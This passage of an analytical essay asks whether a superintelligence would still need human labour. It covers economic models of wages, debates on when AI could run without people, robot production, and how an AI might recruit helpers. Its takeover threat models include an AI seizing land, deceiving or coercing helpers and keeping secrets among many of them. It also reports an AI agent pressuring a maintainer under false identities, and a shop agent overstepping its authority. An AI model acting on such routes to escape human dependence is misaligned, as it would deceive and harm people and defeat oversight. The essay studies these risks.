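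Yudkowsky accepts comparative advantage as a theorem, but he objects that it only compares trading with leaving each other alone. The stronger side could also take the weaker side's resources. In the numerical example above, trade gives the AI 92 designs as well as its four repairs. Suppose it took the person's land instead and used the space and sunlight to run more chips. It would have to do its own repairs, in the time it could have used to make 20 designs. It would still make more designs than it would by trading if the land let it run just over 12 per cent more chips.

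He uses horses as an example of helpers that lost the competition. Cars and tractors didn't abolish comparative advantage, and horses could still pull carts, but their work was no longer worth the cost of feeding them. The number of horses and mules in the United States fell from about 25 million in the 1910s to about 3 million in 1960.

The essay is persuasive against anyone who relies on a superintelligence's generosity, but less so against Hanson, because Arnault doesn't rob people of $77 either, and the law is one reason. It's hard to say whether anything like a court would have authority over a mind that could enclose the Sun. That would require other minds of similar power with an interest in stopping it.

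Even a perfectly law-abiding AI might offer people very little. Suppose a copy costs $1 an hour to run and does a person's daily work in ten minutes. No employer who can rent the copy will pay more for that day's work than

$1 × 10/60 ≈ $0.17

At 17 cents a day, the exchange can still leave both sides better off than no exchange, but the person can starve, because gains from trade don't guarantee any minimum level of wages.

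A shortage of chips would raise the value of human work. If a copy cost $600 an hour, the same day's work would be worth up to $100. But a price that high would also give the AI a strong reason to build more chip factories and end the shortage. How long the shortage lasted would depend on the construction delays that Kelly and Amodei describe, so slower construction would protect wages for longer.

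Katja Grace's *We Don't Trade with Ants* (2023) disputes the argument that a superintelligence wouldn't trade with us because we don't trade with ants. She argues that we don't hire ants because we can't explain to them what we want or agree on a price. She says they could do many useful jobs, such as cleaning the tracks of sliding windows, mending things in narrow cracks and chasing off other insects, and that feeding a colony of a million would cost a few dollars a day. We can't get most of this work by force, and killing the ants would gain us almost nothing.

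People and AIs can talk, so the ant comparison is a poor argument against trade. But a one-minute spoken request would seem to last a week to an AI that runs at 10,000 times human speed, though it could mostly solve this by leaving the conversation to a slower copy. A qualitatively smarter AI might have more trouble if it needed work done that it couldn't explain to the workers. Speech also doesn't help people whose labour is worth less than the supervision it takes, which is why firms turn down many willing applicants who speak the language well.

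### Competence and coordination

How much a firm would pay for human work also depends on how well AIs work together. In *Organizing Intelligence*, Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) of Google DeepMind model this mathematically. They present their results as scenarios that follow from their assumptions, not as forecasts.

The model separates two sorts of ability. Competence is skill at the work itself, such as coding or writing. Coordination is the ability to work well with others. In the paper's main example, a firm with m members, human or AI, produces this much per member:

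output per member = L × e^(φm/(1+m)) × (1+m)^(y\*) ÷ (1+m)

L is the firm's competence and y\* is its members' average coordination. The term with φ is the benefit of dividing up the work, which is large at first and then levels off. The last two terms represent what members gain by building on one another's work and the attention they lose by keeping up with more colleagues.

To find the best size, compare what one more member adds and takes away. In proportional terms, finer division of labour adds about φ/(1+m)², while the strain of coordination takes away (1 − y\*)/(1+m). These are equal when

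m = φ/(1 − y\*) − 1

The best firm size does not depend on L, although a more competent workforce produces more at every size. It depends heavily on coordination. Imas and colleagues set φ at 1.75, which makes the best size 6 members when y\* is 0.75, 16 or 17 when it is 0.9, and 174 when it is 0.99. Once y\* reaches 1, there is no best size, because a bigger firm always produces more per member.

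The example has fourteen people. Six are coders, who score 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and six are writers, who have the opposite scores. The other two are coordinators, who score 1 at both tasks but are much better at helping others work together. A firm's weaker skill holds it back, so a firm of only coders or only writers has a competence of 1.8, while a firm with equal numbers of each has a competence of 5. An AI that scored 3 at both tasks would beat each of these people in an individual test but lose to a mixed team of them. This is called mosaic intelligence, and it helps correct arguments that compare an AI with one person at a time.

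Firms can rent any number of AI copies for 1 each. People won't work for less than 0.25, which is what their time is worth to them outside a job. The firms sell to a deep market, which buys any amount at a steady price, and a niche market, which soon has enough. The first row of the table shows the situation before AI arrives.

| Regime | Firm size | Human employment | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| People only | 7 | All fourteen | Specialists 4.15, coordinators 2.41 |
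| Minimal AGI: about average human ability | AI firms of about 7 copies | All fourteen | Specialists 2.90, coordinators 1.30 |
| Supercompetent AI: better than everyone at both tasks, but no better at coordinating | Still about 7 copies | All fourteen | Specialists 0.39, coordinators 0.48 |
| Supercooperative AI: y\* above 1, with modest task skills | One giant AI firm in the deep market, human and mixed firms in the niche | All specialists, some coordinators | Coordinators 0.25, specialists at least 0.25 |
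| Superintelligence: superhuman at both tasks and at coordinating, with y\* above 1 | One giant AI firm in the deep market, specialists alongside AI firms in the niche | All specialists, no coordinators | Specialists at least 0.25 |

(The 0.25 figures follow from the model's rules. Nobody accepts less than that, and no group with unemployed members can command more.)

People keep nearly all their jobs in every row, but their pay collapses. Specialists lose about nine tenths of their wages when AI becomes supercompetent, even though they are as good at their work as before. Coordinators come to earn more than specialists because each one raises the output of a team of very capable AI copies. When AI also learns to coordinate, the coordinators lose their work.

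The jobs in the bottom row also depend on people accepting a quarter of what a copy costs. When Imas and colleagues raise that minimum to 1, employment can fall to zero well before superintelligence. In one run, a mixed firm gradually replaces its human specialists as the AI's task skills rise from 3 to about 3.3. In another, AI-only firms become cheaper than human ones once the AI's coordination passes roughly 0.85, and all twelve specialists lose their jobs at once. The best firm size at that point is only about 11, so a sudden collapse doesn't require a giant firm.

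Imas and colleagues themselves link their view of organisations to Bostrom's collective superintelligence, and coordination is the ability that turns many copies into a collective superintelligence. Linking competence to quality superintelligence is an interpretation, and the fit is looser. Competence in the model is only a score on tasks that people also do, and a quality superintelligence would presumably also be good at coordinating. The model does not represent speed separately, though a copy that worked twice as fast for the same rent would look like one with twice the output.

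Given those links, the model suggests that better thinking and better organisation would affect people differently. Supercompetent AI leaves firms small, and people who can manage it still benefit. Supercooperative AI takes over the biggest markets even if it is mediocre at the work. AI teams haven't reached that level of cooperation in the experiments that Imas and colleagues cite.

The model can't settle whether a superintelligence would trade, because it assumes markets and property from the start. Firms rent the copies, which have no aims of their own and can't steal a factory or refuse to work. Firms can always rent enough chips at the going rate. The paper also says that regulation, competing AI suppliers and limited capacity would probably prevent a single giant firm in reality. It covers only a superintelligence that has just crossed the threshold, and doesn't follow human employment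 as the superintelligence improves further.

### When nobody would miss the work

In *We Won't Be Missed*, the economist Pascual Restrepo assumes that computers can do all economically valuable work and that computing power keeps growing. He divides work into bottleneck work, such as producing energy, which an economy needs to keep growing, and supplementary work, which might include live entertainment and which an economy can grow without doing more of. In the long run, computers take over all the bottleneck work, because leaving any of it to people would hold growth back. Some supplementary work may stay with people.

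In his model, a worker's wage ends up equal to the value of the computing power it would take to replace her. The 17 cents came from the same rule, and Imas and colleagues also value a worker in a mixed firm by the machine rent she saves. But the wage needn't be tiny. If replacing a person took a tenth of a computer whose time was worth $1,000 a day, she could earn $100 a day. Her wage would be a vanishing part of an economy with trillions of such computers, and labour's share of all income would fall towards zero.

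Imas and colleagues describe the moment when machines overtake people, and Restrepo describes the long run that follows. People may go on working in both cases, but in Restrepo's long run the economy would barely be affected if they stopped. This matters for safety as well as pay, because people would have no bargaining power from threatening to stop work. Nearly all income goes to whoever owns the computers, so people's comfort would depend on still owning some and on the law continuing to recognize their ownership.

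### Need, price and law

Every form of superintelligence would at first depend on people to supply power and do repairs, so it would have to trade with them unless they gave it what it wanted. Once it could do that work itself, it would buy human labour only where that cost less than its own.

A collective superintelligence has the most reason to keep buying from people, if its members think roughly as well as people and coordinate no better than we do. Each copy uses chips that could run another copy, so hiring a person frees chips for other work. The copies can talk to people at an ordinary pace, and in the model of Imas and colleagues they are worth more with a human coordinator among them. A fast mind has less reason to hire, because it could do a large staff's work by itself once it had enough robot arms. A quality superintelligence probably has the least reason, since it is the most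 likely to invent a substitute for whatever people sell.

The collective's reasons for trading with people wouldn't last forever. Cheaper computing would lower the most it would pay for a day's human work, and better coordination would eliminate the human managers' jobs. People could then live well only from what they owned, so the trade would depend on laws protecting their property. A collective of many separate minds with conflicting aims would at least need some law of its own, which could also protect people. A single mind, or a million copies that all wanted the same thing, wouldn't need such law.

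## How many people the machines need to keep running

Until machines can do their own mining, building and repairs, a superintelligence needs human workers, whether it hires them, deceives them or rules them. Estimates of how long this will last differ by decades. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, thinks AI will more likely than not be able to operate without humans by early 2036. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has written a lot about robots and self-driving cars, gives a median estimate of 50 years. He puts the chance of it happening within 20 years below 10 per cent, and the chance that it never happens at 10 or 20 per cent.

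Cotra and Lee debated this in Asterisk in 2026. Cotra guessed that tens of millions of people now keep the world's AIs running, and Lee accepted the guess. They disagreed about how fast and how far that number can fall.

### If everyone dropped dead

In Cotra's test, the AI population has to survive and grow with no humans left. This population includes the AI systems, the chips and power stations they run on, the factories that make this equipment, and the robots that maintain it all.

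Staying switched on is the smaller part of running without humans, because machines wear out and the AIs would have to repair and eventually replace everything they use. They could grow for a while by improving their software to fit more copies on the same chips, but after that they would need more chips, and so more mines, factories and power. Later they would run short of some materials and have to find substitutes. They would also have to manage the heat and pollution from their own industry and prepare for rare disasters such as solar storms.

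An AI with the skill to do all this would still fail the test if people had kept control of the power stations. Cotra sees that as an advantage of the definition, because she expects AI companies and their suppliers to automate whatever they can within a couple of years of being able to. Lee has seen other machines take much longer. About six years before the debate, he wrote that the small delivery robots Starship was running on a university campus seemed about to be everywhere. They needed no breakthrough, and Starship has grown a lot, but they still aren't everywhere. He suspects this is due to a mixture of repair costs, engineering work and thin profits. Chip makers earn far more than food couriers, so profits should be less of a problem in the AI industry, but repairs might be just as much of a problem there.

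### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

Farms use many machines, but if no human could do farm work, the tractors would stop and output would fall to zero. In a later post on her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra writes that this is true of every major sector, and names the thresholds a sector would cross on its way to full automation.

| Threshold | What it means |
|---|---|
| Adequacy | Without people, the machines still produce something, however slowly |
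| Parity | Removing the AIs would slow the sector down more than removing the people |
| Supremacy | Removing the people would raise output |

She applies them to AI research and to AI production, meaning the whole chain of mines, factories and power stations behind an AI. She thinks today's AI agents would probably get stuck within weeks if they took over all the research, though tens of thousands of them writing heaps of bad code might still push the field forward a little over several years. She expects adequacy in research within a couple of years, parity perhaps two years after that, and supremacy within another year, which adds up to about 2031.

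By then, she argues, AIs could learn physical skills from far less data than they need now. Production would then "mainly be a matter of" installing AI in enough places and building enough robots for it to use. This order fits her January forecast, in which a self-sufficient population might exist by early 2031. But nearly all of Lee's worries are about the production stage.

Producing enough chips is also not quite the same as being self-sufficient. A factory that makes 1,000 chips a year, each lasting six years, can sustain at most 6,000 working chips. If the loss of all human workers cut the world's output from ten million chips a year to 1,000, the AI population would shrink to what 6,000 chips could run. It would survive at that size only if the machines could also replace the factory when it wore out, and it could grow only if they could build a second one.

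### How long the chips last

The number of working chips that a given rate of production can sustain is proportional to how long each chip lasts, so it matters whether AI Impacts or Byrnes is closer to the true lifetime. The lower estimate, five to seven years, is about as long as large cloud companies take to write off their servers. But a company may retire a working chip because a newer one does more with the same electricity, and an AI without suppliers wouldn't. The lower estimate is therefore probably too low for carefully maintained chips, although nobody has run today's kind of AI chip for decades.

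Chips wouldn't all fail at once. If they fail at random and last six years on average, about 19 per cent still work after ten years. If they last 20 years on average, about 61 per cent do. An AI that had killed everyone would more likely lose its electricity first, since the grid, unlike the chips, needs constant attention.

AI Impacts' argument about practice is better than its argument about wear. An AI couldn't be confident of rebuilding its supply chain until it had tried. Robots with perfect hands wouldn't be enough, since most people have fully capable hands and still need years to learn a trade. Practising in secret would be difficult because chip factories and power stations are hard to hide. One reader complained that the essay never considers how an AI would try to solve these problems, and so misses obvious partial remedies. The complaint is fair, since the AI could hoard spare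 parts or start again on a small scale, as in Byrnes's salvage argument. It might not need secrecy if people seeking profit had already given AIs years of practice in real factories.

*AI 2027* relies on this last possibility. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, a misaligned AI in that scenario could move against humans as early as 2030, once it has automated enough of the economy to survive without them. Another forum essay, *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*, describes an AI that first takes over one country through humans it controls, then builds its robots there, underground where possible. Its rough guess is that this might take around a year, with chip factories as the main difficulty. A year looks much too short, because chip factories are far harder to build than robot factories. *How Fast Could Robot Production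 Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates that a robot factory alone takes six to nine months in China with unlimited money, and two years or more in most Western countries.

### From the mine to the data centre

In rough outline, an AI's supply chain starts with quartz pure enough for chip making, which comes from a few specialised mines. Other plants turn the quartz into silicon wafers and print circuits on them. Builders put up the data centres, and power companies supply them with electricity. The robots that would take over all this work need their own supply chain. Machines already do much of the routine work at each step.

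| Step | What machines already do | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Mining | Drive ore lorries at some large mines | Blast rock, clear blockages, maintain the lorries |
| Chip making | Carry wafers on overhead tracks, print and etch them | Install, adjust and repair the machines |
| Power | Run solar farms and many dams for days with nobody on site | Overhaul equipment, mend lines after storms |
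| Data centres | Move work away from failed servers | Replace parts, look after the cooling, build new halls |
| Robot making | Weld, and cut parts to shape | Do much of the assembly and testing |

People mostly do the tasks that the machines don't cover. Lee expects companies to automate 95 to 99 per cent of many jobs with cheap, specialised machines and hire a person for the rest, such as carrying a box of parts to a robot arm that can't fetch it.

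That would be a huge change for the workers, but it would leave the AIs far from independent. Suppose 30 million people now sustain them. If machines took over 95 per cent of the work, 1.5 million people would still be needed, and at 99 per cent, 300,000 would. To reduce the number to 1,000, machines would have to do all but one 30,000th of the work. These figures assume the AI population stays the same size. If it grew tenfold with the same methods, it would need ten times as many people.

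Binder (2026) argues in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that if people must still do one task in 20, production can grow 20-fold before it needs more workers, because people whose jobs were automated can do the remaining tasks. He is right about growth, but an economy 20 times larger would still employ as many people as before, and production would stop if they left.

### Thousands or millions

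In the debate, Cotra asked whether a few thousand people could be enough if millions of robots did everything else. Lee said no, mainly because of geography. If the AIs need something from a mine in Chile, someone has to be at that mine when a machine jams. People would also be needed in crawl spaces, in forests and at telephone poles all over the world.

A simple calculation supports him. Suppose 10,000 mines, plants and ports each need one person on call at all times. A week has 168 hours, so each site needs about 4.2 people working 40-hour weeks, or 42,000 people in all, even if nobody does more than ten minutes' work a day. Making robots could alone require more people than that. Denain and Rivière estimate that factories making ten million humanoids a year would employ 40,000 to 120,000 people at ordinary staffing levels, not counting those who make the parts.

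Lee put the total in the millions at least, perhaps tens or hundreds of millions, but admitted that he hadn't worked it out. Cotra hadn't either, but her question changes what kind of people the machines would need. An AI that knew how every machine worked could direct unskilled helpers through cameras and earpieces, so it could carry on without the experts. Lee agreed that an AI could run a whole society this way, a decade or more before robots could replace its workers, if enough people put up with it. The number of helpers matters a great deal to an AI that wants power, because a few thousand people are much easier to recruit or coerce than ten million.

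### Hands and repairs

Cotra asks whether humanoid robots do so little useful work because of bad bodies or bad brains, and leans towards brains. Binder gives the best evidence for this. Operators have used remote-controlled arms to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and people with amputated hands have farmed and welded with a split hook, two rigid fingers worked by a cable, with no sense of touch. These examples show that a good mind can do a lot with a poor hand. Binder also notes that remote control was worthwhile only where nobody could go in person, which suggests it was slow or expensive.

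Robot makers seem to agree with Lee that the human hand is hard to copy, since Tesla's current Optimus robot has about 50 actuators in each hand. But Denain and Rivière point out that the company Physical Intelligence gets high-precision results with simple grippers, and Lee concedes that cheap, reliable robots with clumsy hands could do most tasks if the world's machines had bigger knobs. Poor hands therefore seem more likely to delay machines' independence from humans than to prevent it.

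Repairs are a harder problem. A human body can work for decades and heals its own cuts. Lee imagines a robot that goes back to the factory every week because a motor in its elbow has worn out. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot pays for itself in six weeks if it works around the clock and replaces labour that costs $30 an hour. If it broke down for good after one week, it would have done only about $5,000 worth of work.

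With no people left, robot time would matter rather than prices. A fleet can keep itself going only if each robot works for longer between breakdowns than other robots spend repairing it and making the parts. If a robot runs for 168 hours and its repair takes 20 hours of robot time, the fleet spends about 12 per cent of its working time on repairs. If the repair takes 200 hours, the fleet shrinks until no robots are working. Lee notes that a small fleet could get by with weekly breakdowns, so the reliability that the AIs need depends partly on how many robots they need.

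### Counting the robots

Denain and Rivière estimate that factories made roughly 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Output had been doubling every six months, but they don't trust that trend because it started from almost nothing and most buyers want the robots for research or marketing.

Nobody knows exactly how many humanoid robots were shipped in 2026. For the first half of the year, ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) gives worldwide counts of 19,100 from one research firm and 22,000 from another, Counterpoint, while a Chinese industry group counted over 30,000 from Chinese makers alone. Chinese makers shipped more than 97 per cent of the world's total, according to TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026). Counterpoint later counted over 38,000 worldwide for the first nine months, according to Vedomosti's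 *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026). If the last quarter matches the third, the year's total will be about 54,000, more than three times the estimate for 2025.

Most of the growth in robot numbers came from service work, such as greeting visitors in shops and theme parks, while factories and warehouses mostly ran trials. One operator of Chinese theme parks expects to have about 1,000 robots from a single maker by the end of the year. Prices have fallen a long way. Unitree, one of the two largest makers, sells a child-sized humanoid for about $13,500.

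Parts would soon limit a faster increase. Each large joint needs a reducer, a set of gears that turns a motor's fast, weak spin into a slow, strong one. The world makes about three million of one important type a year, and a humanoid uses six, so present output would be enough for at most 500,000 robots a year, even if nobody else bought any. The research firm Smart Analytics Global predicts the same number for 2030, according to An ninh Thủ đô's *Trung Quốc chiếm hơn 97% lượng robot hình người xuất xưởng*. Making 500,000 a year would support a working population of 2.5 million if each robot lasted five years, but fewer than 10,000 if each lasted a week.

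Reducers are much easier to make than chips, and their supply could grow. Denain and Rivière think that if robots suddenly became very useful at the end of 2027, factories could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year three years later, and might manage 5 to 10 million. Even if output then stayed at 5 million a year, there would be 25 million more robots by the beginning of 2036. The number of robots therefore doesn't rule out Cotra's forecast, provided they become useful in time and last for years. *AI 2027*'s earliest date is much harder to meet, because most of those robots wouldn't exist yet.

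### Robots that build robots

Denain and Rivière leave out robots that build other robots. Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, focus on them and describe three stages. First, AIs direct human workers, which the essay argues could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Then robots replace the workers, and the combined stock of robots and factories doubles about once a year using present technology. Finally, very small machines take over production. Davidson and MacAskill, in *When will AI transform the physical world?*, later discussed the case for doubling every week and the limits natural resources would set.

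The machines' dependence on human labour could rise for several years before it fell, even as AI improved. In the opening stage, a boom in building robots and factories would need builders, and Binder also thinks more people might work in factories while it lasted.

Binder reaches a similar doubling time by another method. He uses American government tables that record what 402 industries bought from one another in 2017, and calculates how fast the whole system could expand if it made its own workers. The answer is about a year, or well under two with construction delays. Today's economy grows far more slowly because extra factories would have no one to staff them, so people consume about four fifths of what they produce. An automated economy could put nearly everything back into machinery:

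doubling time ≈ shortest possible doubling time ÷ share of output reinvested

Binder's economy doubles every 20 months if it reinvests half its output. By this rule, it would double in about 10 months if it reinvested everything, and in a little over eight years if it reinvested a tenth. Growth would be slower at first, because the first doubling of electricity supply would take about four years.

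Both calculations describe what happens once machines can do every job in the chain. They don't help much with Lee's question of when that will be, since they assume that AI has mastered all the thinking involved and can run the robots well. But if they're right, a group of machines that could keep itself running without people wouldn't stay small for long. A million robots that doubled in number every year would become about a billion after ten years.

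A plan for industry on the Moon gives some idea of which jobs machines would take over last. In a 2016 paper, which Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark summarises in his newsletter *Import AI 480*, NASA researchers proposed landing 12 to 41 tonnes of equipment and letting it grow into a complete industry over a few decades. The first machines would make gases, crude metals and solar cells. From the third of six generations, robots would have frames made on the Moon, but their cameras, computers, motors and sensors would still come from Earth. Only the last generation would make all its own electronics. An AI on an Earth without people could salvage electronics while it developed the ability to make them, but the supply would be limited.

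### Skill that nobody wrote down

Lee thinks that if everybody in the semiconductor industry disappeared and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Thousands of people in Taiwan have tacit knowledge, such as which settings a particular machine needs to avoid a particular fault. AI Impacts makes the same point and adds that other organisations have found this expertise hard to copy.

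Cotra answers that companies will train AIs on this knowledge because they can profit from it, and that later AIs may need less of it because they will read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error. Lee doubted that it would be profitable, saying that chip factories have probably automated most of their routine work already and that it isn't clear they would run much faster without the remaining people. Clara Collier, who chaired the debate, replied that demand for chips is growing and that attempts to make more of them in America run into a shortage of trained workers. Capturing the skill is therefore profitable, at least at the chip factories. She then asked Cotra about a harder case, the thousands of duller suppliers further up the chain, where automation pays less. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to do that work too.

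Some of this knowledge is manual skill. Collier mentioned the roboticist Rodney Brooks's argument that engineers lack the sensors to record what a skilled hand feels, so they have no data to train a robot on. Meta has since described a knitted glove called Tactus that measures the force at each fingertip and tracks the hand's position even when an object hides it from a camera. Clark suggests that an AI might pay people to wear such gloves. The glove weakens the claim that nobody can collect the data, though it doesn't capture everything a hand feels.

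Trial and error may be the better way to learn in the long run, but it damages equipment. A new worker who ruins a batch of wafers can get another batch, but an AI with no suppliers would be learning on machines it couldn't yet replace. It would do much better to learn while people could still sell it spare parts.

### What speed, numbers and quality change

Faster thinking helps an AI use its robots well, because objects keep moving while it decides, but it doesn't give the AI more robots. Clark reports on Realtime-Bench, which tests the effect of thinking speed through games and web tasks where delay does harm. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the best pass rate in real time, at 36 per cent. When the clock stopped while the models thought, some that reason at length had pass rates above 70 or even 80 per cent. Faster thinking could close that gap, but once a robot reacts as quickly as its motors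 allow, thinking even faster would not improve its work.

A collective superintelligence is better suited to this problem, because its many copies can attend to many places at once. If one copy gained tacit knowledge of how a particular machine in Taiwan behaves, the others could have it within minutes, while a human apprentice takes years. The collective would still need a robot in each place.

Quality is the only one of the three advantages that could greatly reduce the number of bodies needed, because a better designer could change the process. Binder points out that production demands dexterity because engineers designed it for workers with hands, and that robots could have their tools bolted onto their arms. The plan for the Moon uses cruder computer chips because they are easier to make there. A reader of *The Industrial Explosion* proposed robots grown from something like fruit flies,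 which can double their mass every one to three days and wouldn't depend on worldwide supply chains. That is speculation, and Lee thinks even very capable AIs might take decades to develop a new kind of technology. But a more modest redesign that cut the number of sites from 10,000 to 100 would reduce the number of people on call from 42,000 to 420, even if the robots didn't improve.

### The number to watch

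Lee would change his mind if cheap, easily repaired humanoid robots spread quickly. He treats them as the warning sign because specialised machines usually leave some of the work to a person. Cotra would count any automation of the chain as a sign, and would lengthen her forecast for the robot route if general-purpose robotics made no progress in the next couple of years. Robot shipments can't settle their disagreement, because a million robots could go to theme parks without replacing anyone an AI depends on. A clever redesign of one chip factory might replace thousands of those workers.

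Cotra most wants a map of the whole chain that shows how many people could die today without affecting the AIs, and how that number changes each year. Companies could collect much of the evidence by locking everyone out of a mine, a chip factory or a power station and timing how long it kept working. The tests would have to include repairs, and companies would have to trace whether the spare parts came from plants that could pass the same test. If the longest runs went from days to years at every step, Lee would be wrong whatever the robots looked like. If they stayed at days in even one essential industry, Cotra's date would be too early. AI Impacts considers it obviously dangerous to ask an AI to prove that it can rebuild itself, so testing the plants one at a time, with people ready to go back in, would be wiser.

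## Whether human help can be had without informed consent

If a superintelligence still needed people's help, they wouldn't have to understand what they were working towards. In medicine, informed consent means that a patient agrees to an operation after learning what it involves, and very little ordinary work meets that standard.

The helpers' agreement is also separate from the permission of people who could stop the system. These people often give permission just by not interfering. One official's order could stop an AI even if it had ten thousand contented employees, and an AI with every licence it needed could still be unable to find anyone willing to clean its cooling towers.

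### Ways of getting help

An AI that needed physical work done could hire, persuade, deceive or force a person, or find an ally who wanted the same thing.

| How the AI gets help | What the helper knows | What could end the help |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring | The task and the pay, perhaps not the customer | A missed payment or a better offer |
| Persuasion | Some reasons for helping, possibly one-sided | Second thoughts |
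| Deception | A false story | Finding out the truth |
| Coercion | That refusing will bring harm | Escape, sabotage or rescue |
| Alliance | Most or all of the aim | A change of heart, or arrest |

Hiring is the least trouble because it requires no lies. People seldom ask who a customer is if the work is legal and the money arrives. Coercion is harder than it looks for a mind without a body. Slave economies lasted for centuries, so forced labour can sustain a large system, but they relied on overseers and soldiers who took part willingly. An AI without robots would need such people too. (Blackmail works at a distance, but its victims have a strong reason to go to the police.)

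Few people would knowingly help an AI against other people, but it might not need many. If one person in a million were willing, the AI would have about 8,000 allies worldwide. That might be enough if the machines needed only a few thousand workers and the allies lived in the right places, but it would be far too few if Lee is right that the machines need millions. Lee also doubted, in Asterisk, that people would put up with a society in which an AI gave them orders through earpieces.

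### One helper or ten million

Secrets are harder to keep among many people. Suppose an AI deceives n helpers, and each has a chance p of working out the truth and reporting it. If they decide independently, then

chance that nobody reports it = (1 − p)ⁿ

If each helper independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of exposing the secret, an AI with ten helpers keeps it 99 per cent of the time. With 1,000 helpers it does so 37 per cent of the time, and with 10,000 about once in 22,000 attempts. Real helpers also talk to one another, which makes the secret harder to keep, although the authorities may ignore the first report.

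An AI that needs only one helper can improve its chances by asking more people. If each person had a 1 per cent chance of agreeing, asking 500 people would give it a more than 99 per cent chance of finding at least one helper. But nearly 500 people would have refused, and any of them could report it.

A superintelligence that needs one particular person's agreement cannot turn to someone else. In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, reported that an AI agent had used false identities to pressure a software maintainer, who refused.

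This arithmetic doesn't apply to the tens of millions of people who already keep AIs running, because they do it openly, for wages. An AI with hidden aims could rely on their work as long as they had no reason to stop. Their number becomes decisive once they know the AI is working against them, because an AI that needed ten million of them would have to keep as many people as live in a medium-sized country working against their will.

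### Fourteen minutes of persuasion

The best evidence on persuasion comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at AISI, the University of Oxford and two other universities. It reports four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text message for about 14 minutes, and rated their agreement again. Their partner was either a person or one of several leading AI models, and the researchers didn't tell them which. The table gives the change in agreement compared with people who had chatted about a neutral subject.

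| Human persuaders | Change they produced, in points | The AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters picked the issues, spent about eight paid hours researching them and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Forty-three of them came back for another eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI and look up what it would have written in their place. Their results improved by one point, which could have been chance.

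In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers, whose firm had raised money for the charity for seven years, increased the average gift by about 7 pence. The AI increased it by about 21 pence.

Hackenburg and colleagues also tested what gave the AI its advantage. The AI normally wrote 294 words in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human length and speed, it did exactly as well as the coached debaters. Under these limits, it also made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of about 37. The number of claims predicted how far people changed their minds, and false claims worked about as well as true ones.

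So the advantage in these experiments seems to have come from speed. At human speed, the models were as good as the best debaters in the study but no better. One would expect a quality superintelligence to gain more from persuasion than the other two forms, because it might find the one argument that moves a particular person, but today's models don't show this.

The effects also faded. The researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, typically ten months after the conversations about policy. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect. The effect on donations had disappeared after about four and a half months. Repeated conversations might keep an effect going, but nobody has tested that here.

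In Yudkowsky's example, a helper mixes some vials for a stranger one afternoon, which is a small commitment, a little like giving away part of a £1 bonus. Keeping a technician working at a power station for years requires far more commitment from her, especially if her neighbours think she is a traitor. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that they tested only text messages between strangers, with small stakes and paid volunteers. People may resist more when a request could lose them their job or their freedom, and they may listen more to a friend than to any machine.

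A collective superintelligence would gain most from reaching many people at once. If each conversation took 14 minutes, one copy could hold about 100 a day, so a million copies could talk to 100 million people a day. A single fast system could do nearly as well by talking to others while each person reads and types, which takes up most of the 14 minutes. Either way, people would have to give the AI their attention, and the study paid its participants to do so.

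### An AI as the boss

Companies have begun to test whether people will take orders from an AI. In 2025, Anthropic and the start-up Andon Labs put a version of Claude, called Claudius, in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's office. The shop lost money, and Anthropic concluded that "we would not hire Claudius". Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with newer models and better tools, in which loss-making weeks largely disappeared.

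Claudius was still easy to fool. One employee persuaded it, without evidence, that a whole section of the company had voted for a particular name for the shop's AI chief executive, and it then announced that a member of staff had won the job. When somebody reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to recruit that person as a security officer for $10 an hour. The offer was below California's minimum wage, and Claudius had no authority to employ anyone. People stocked the shelves throughout, and Claudius had to check with a human before it bought anything.

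In April 2026, Andon Labs opened a shop in San Francisco run by an agent called Luna, also based on Claude, and gave it $100,000 to spend. Luna chose the stock and hired two people. According to SFist's *New Boutique in SF’s Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026), Luna didn't tell them at the start of their interviews that an AI would be their only boss. When one of them asked whether he would speak to a human during the hiring process, Luna said no, and he still took the job. This is mild evidence against Lee's doubt, though selling candles for a guaranteed wage is very different from living under an AI government.

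Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000* reports that after four months Luna had three employees and was down $62,000. Luna was a lenient boss and had approved every request for time off, even when this meant closing the shop. One worker said she had to "boss the boss" because it forgot things.

*An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna, the AI manager, forgot its own attendance policy. One employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts, but Luna recommended dismissal only after Andon Labs told it to look up its rules. People at the company then reviewed the decision and carried it out.

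Andon Labs also runs a café in Stockholm under an agent called Mona. Fortune (2026) reports that when the café needed a barista, Mona advertised the job, interviewed candidates by phone and made offers by itself. By mid-May the café had spent most of its budget of over $21,000 and made about $5,700 in sales, according to The Hustle's *What happens when your AI boss is kinda dumb?*. Mona once ordered 120 eggs for the café, which had no stove. ynet's *הסיוט הגדול הגיע*, an Israeli news report, says that Mona began cutting back on such orders after the company moved it to a different model.

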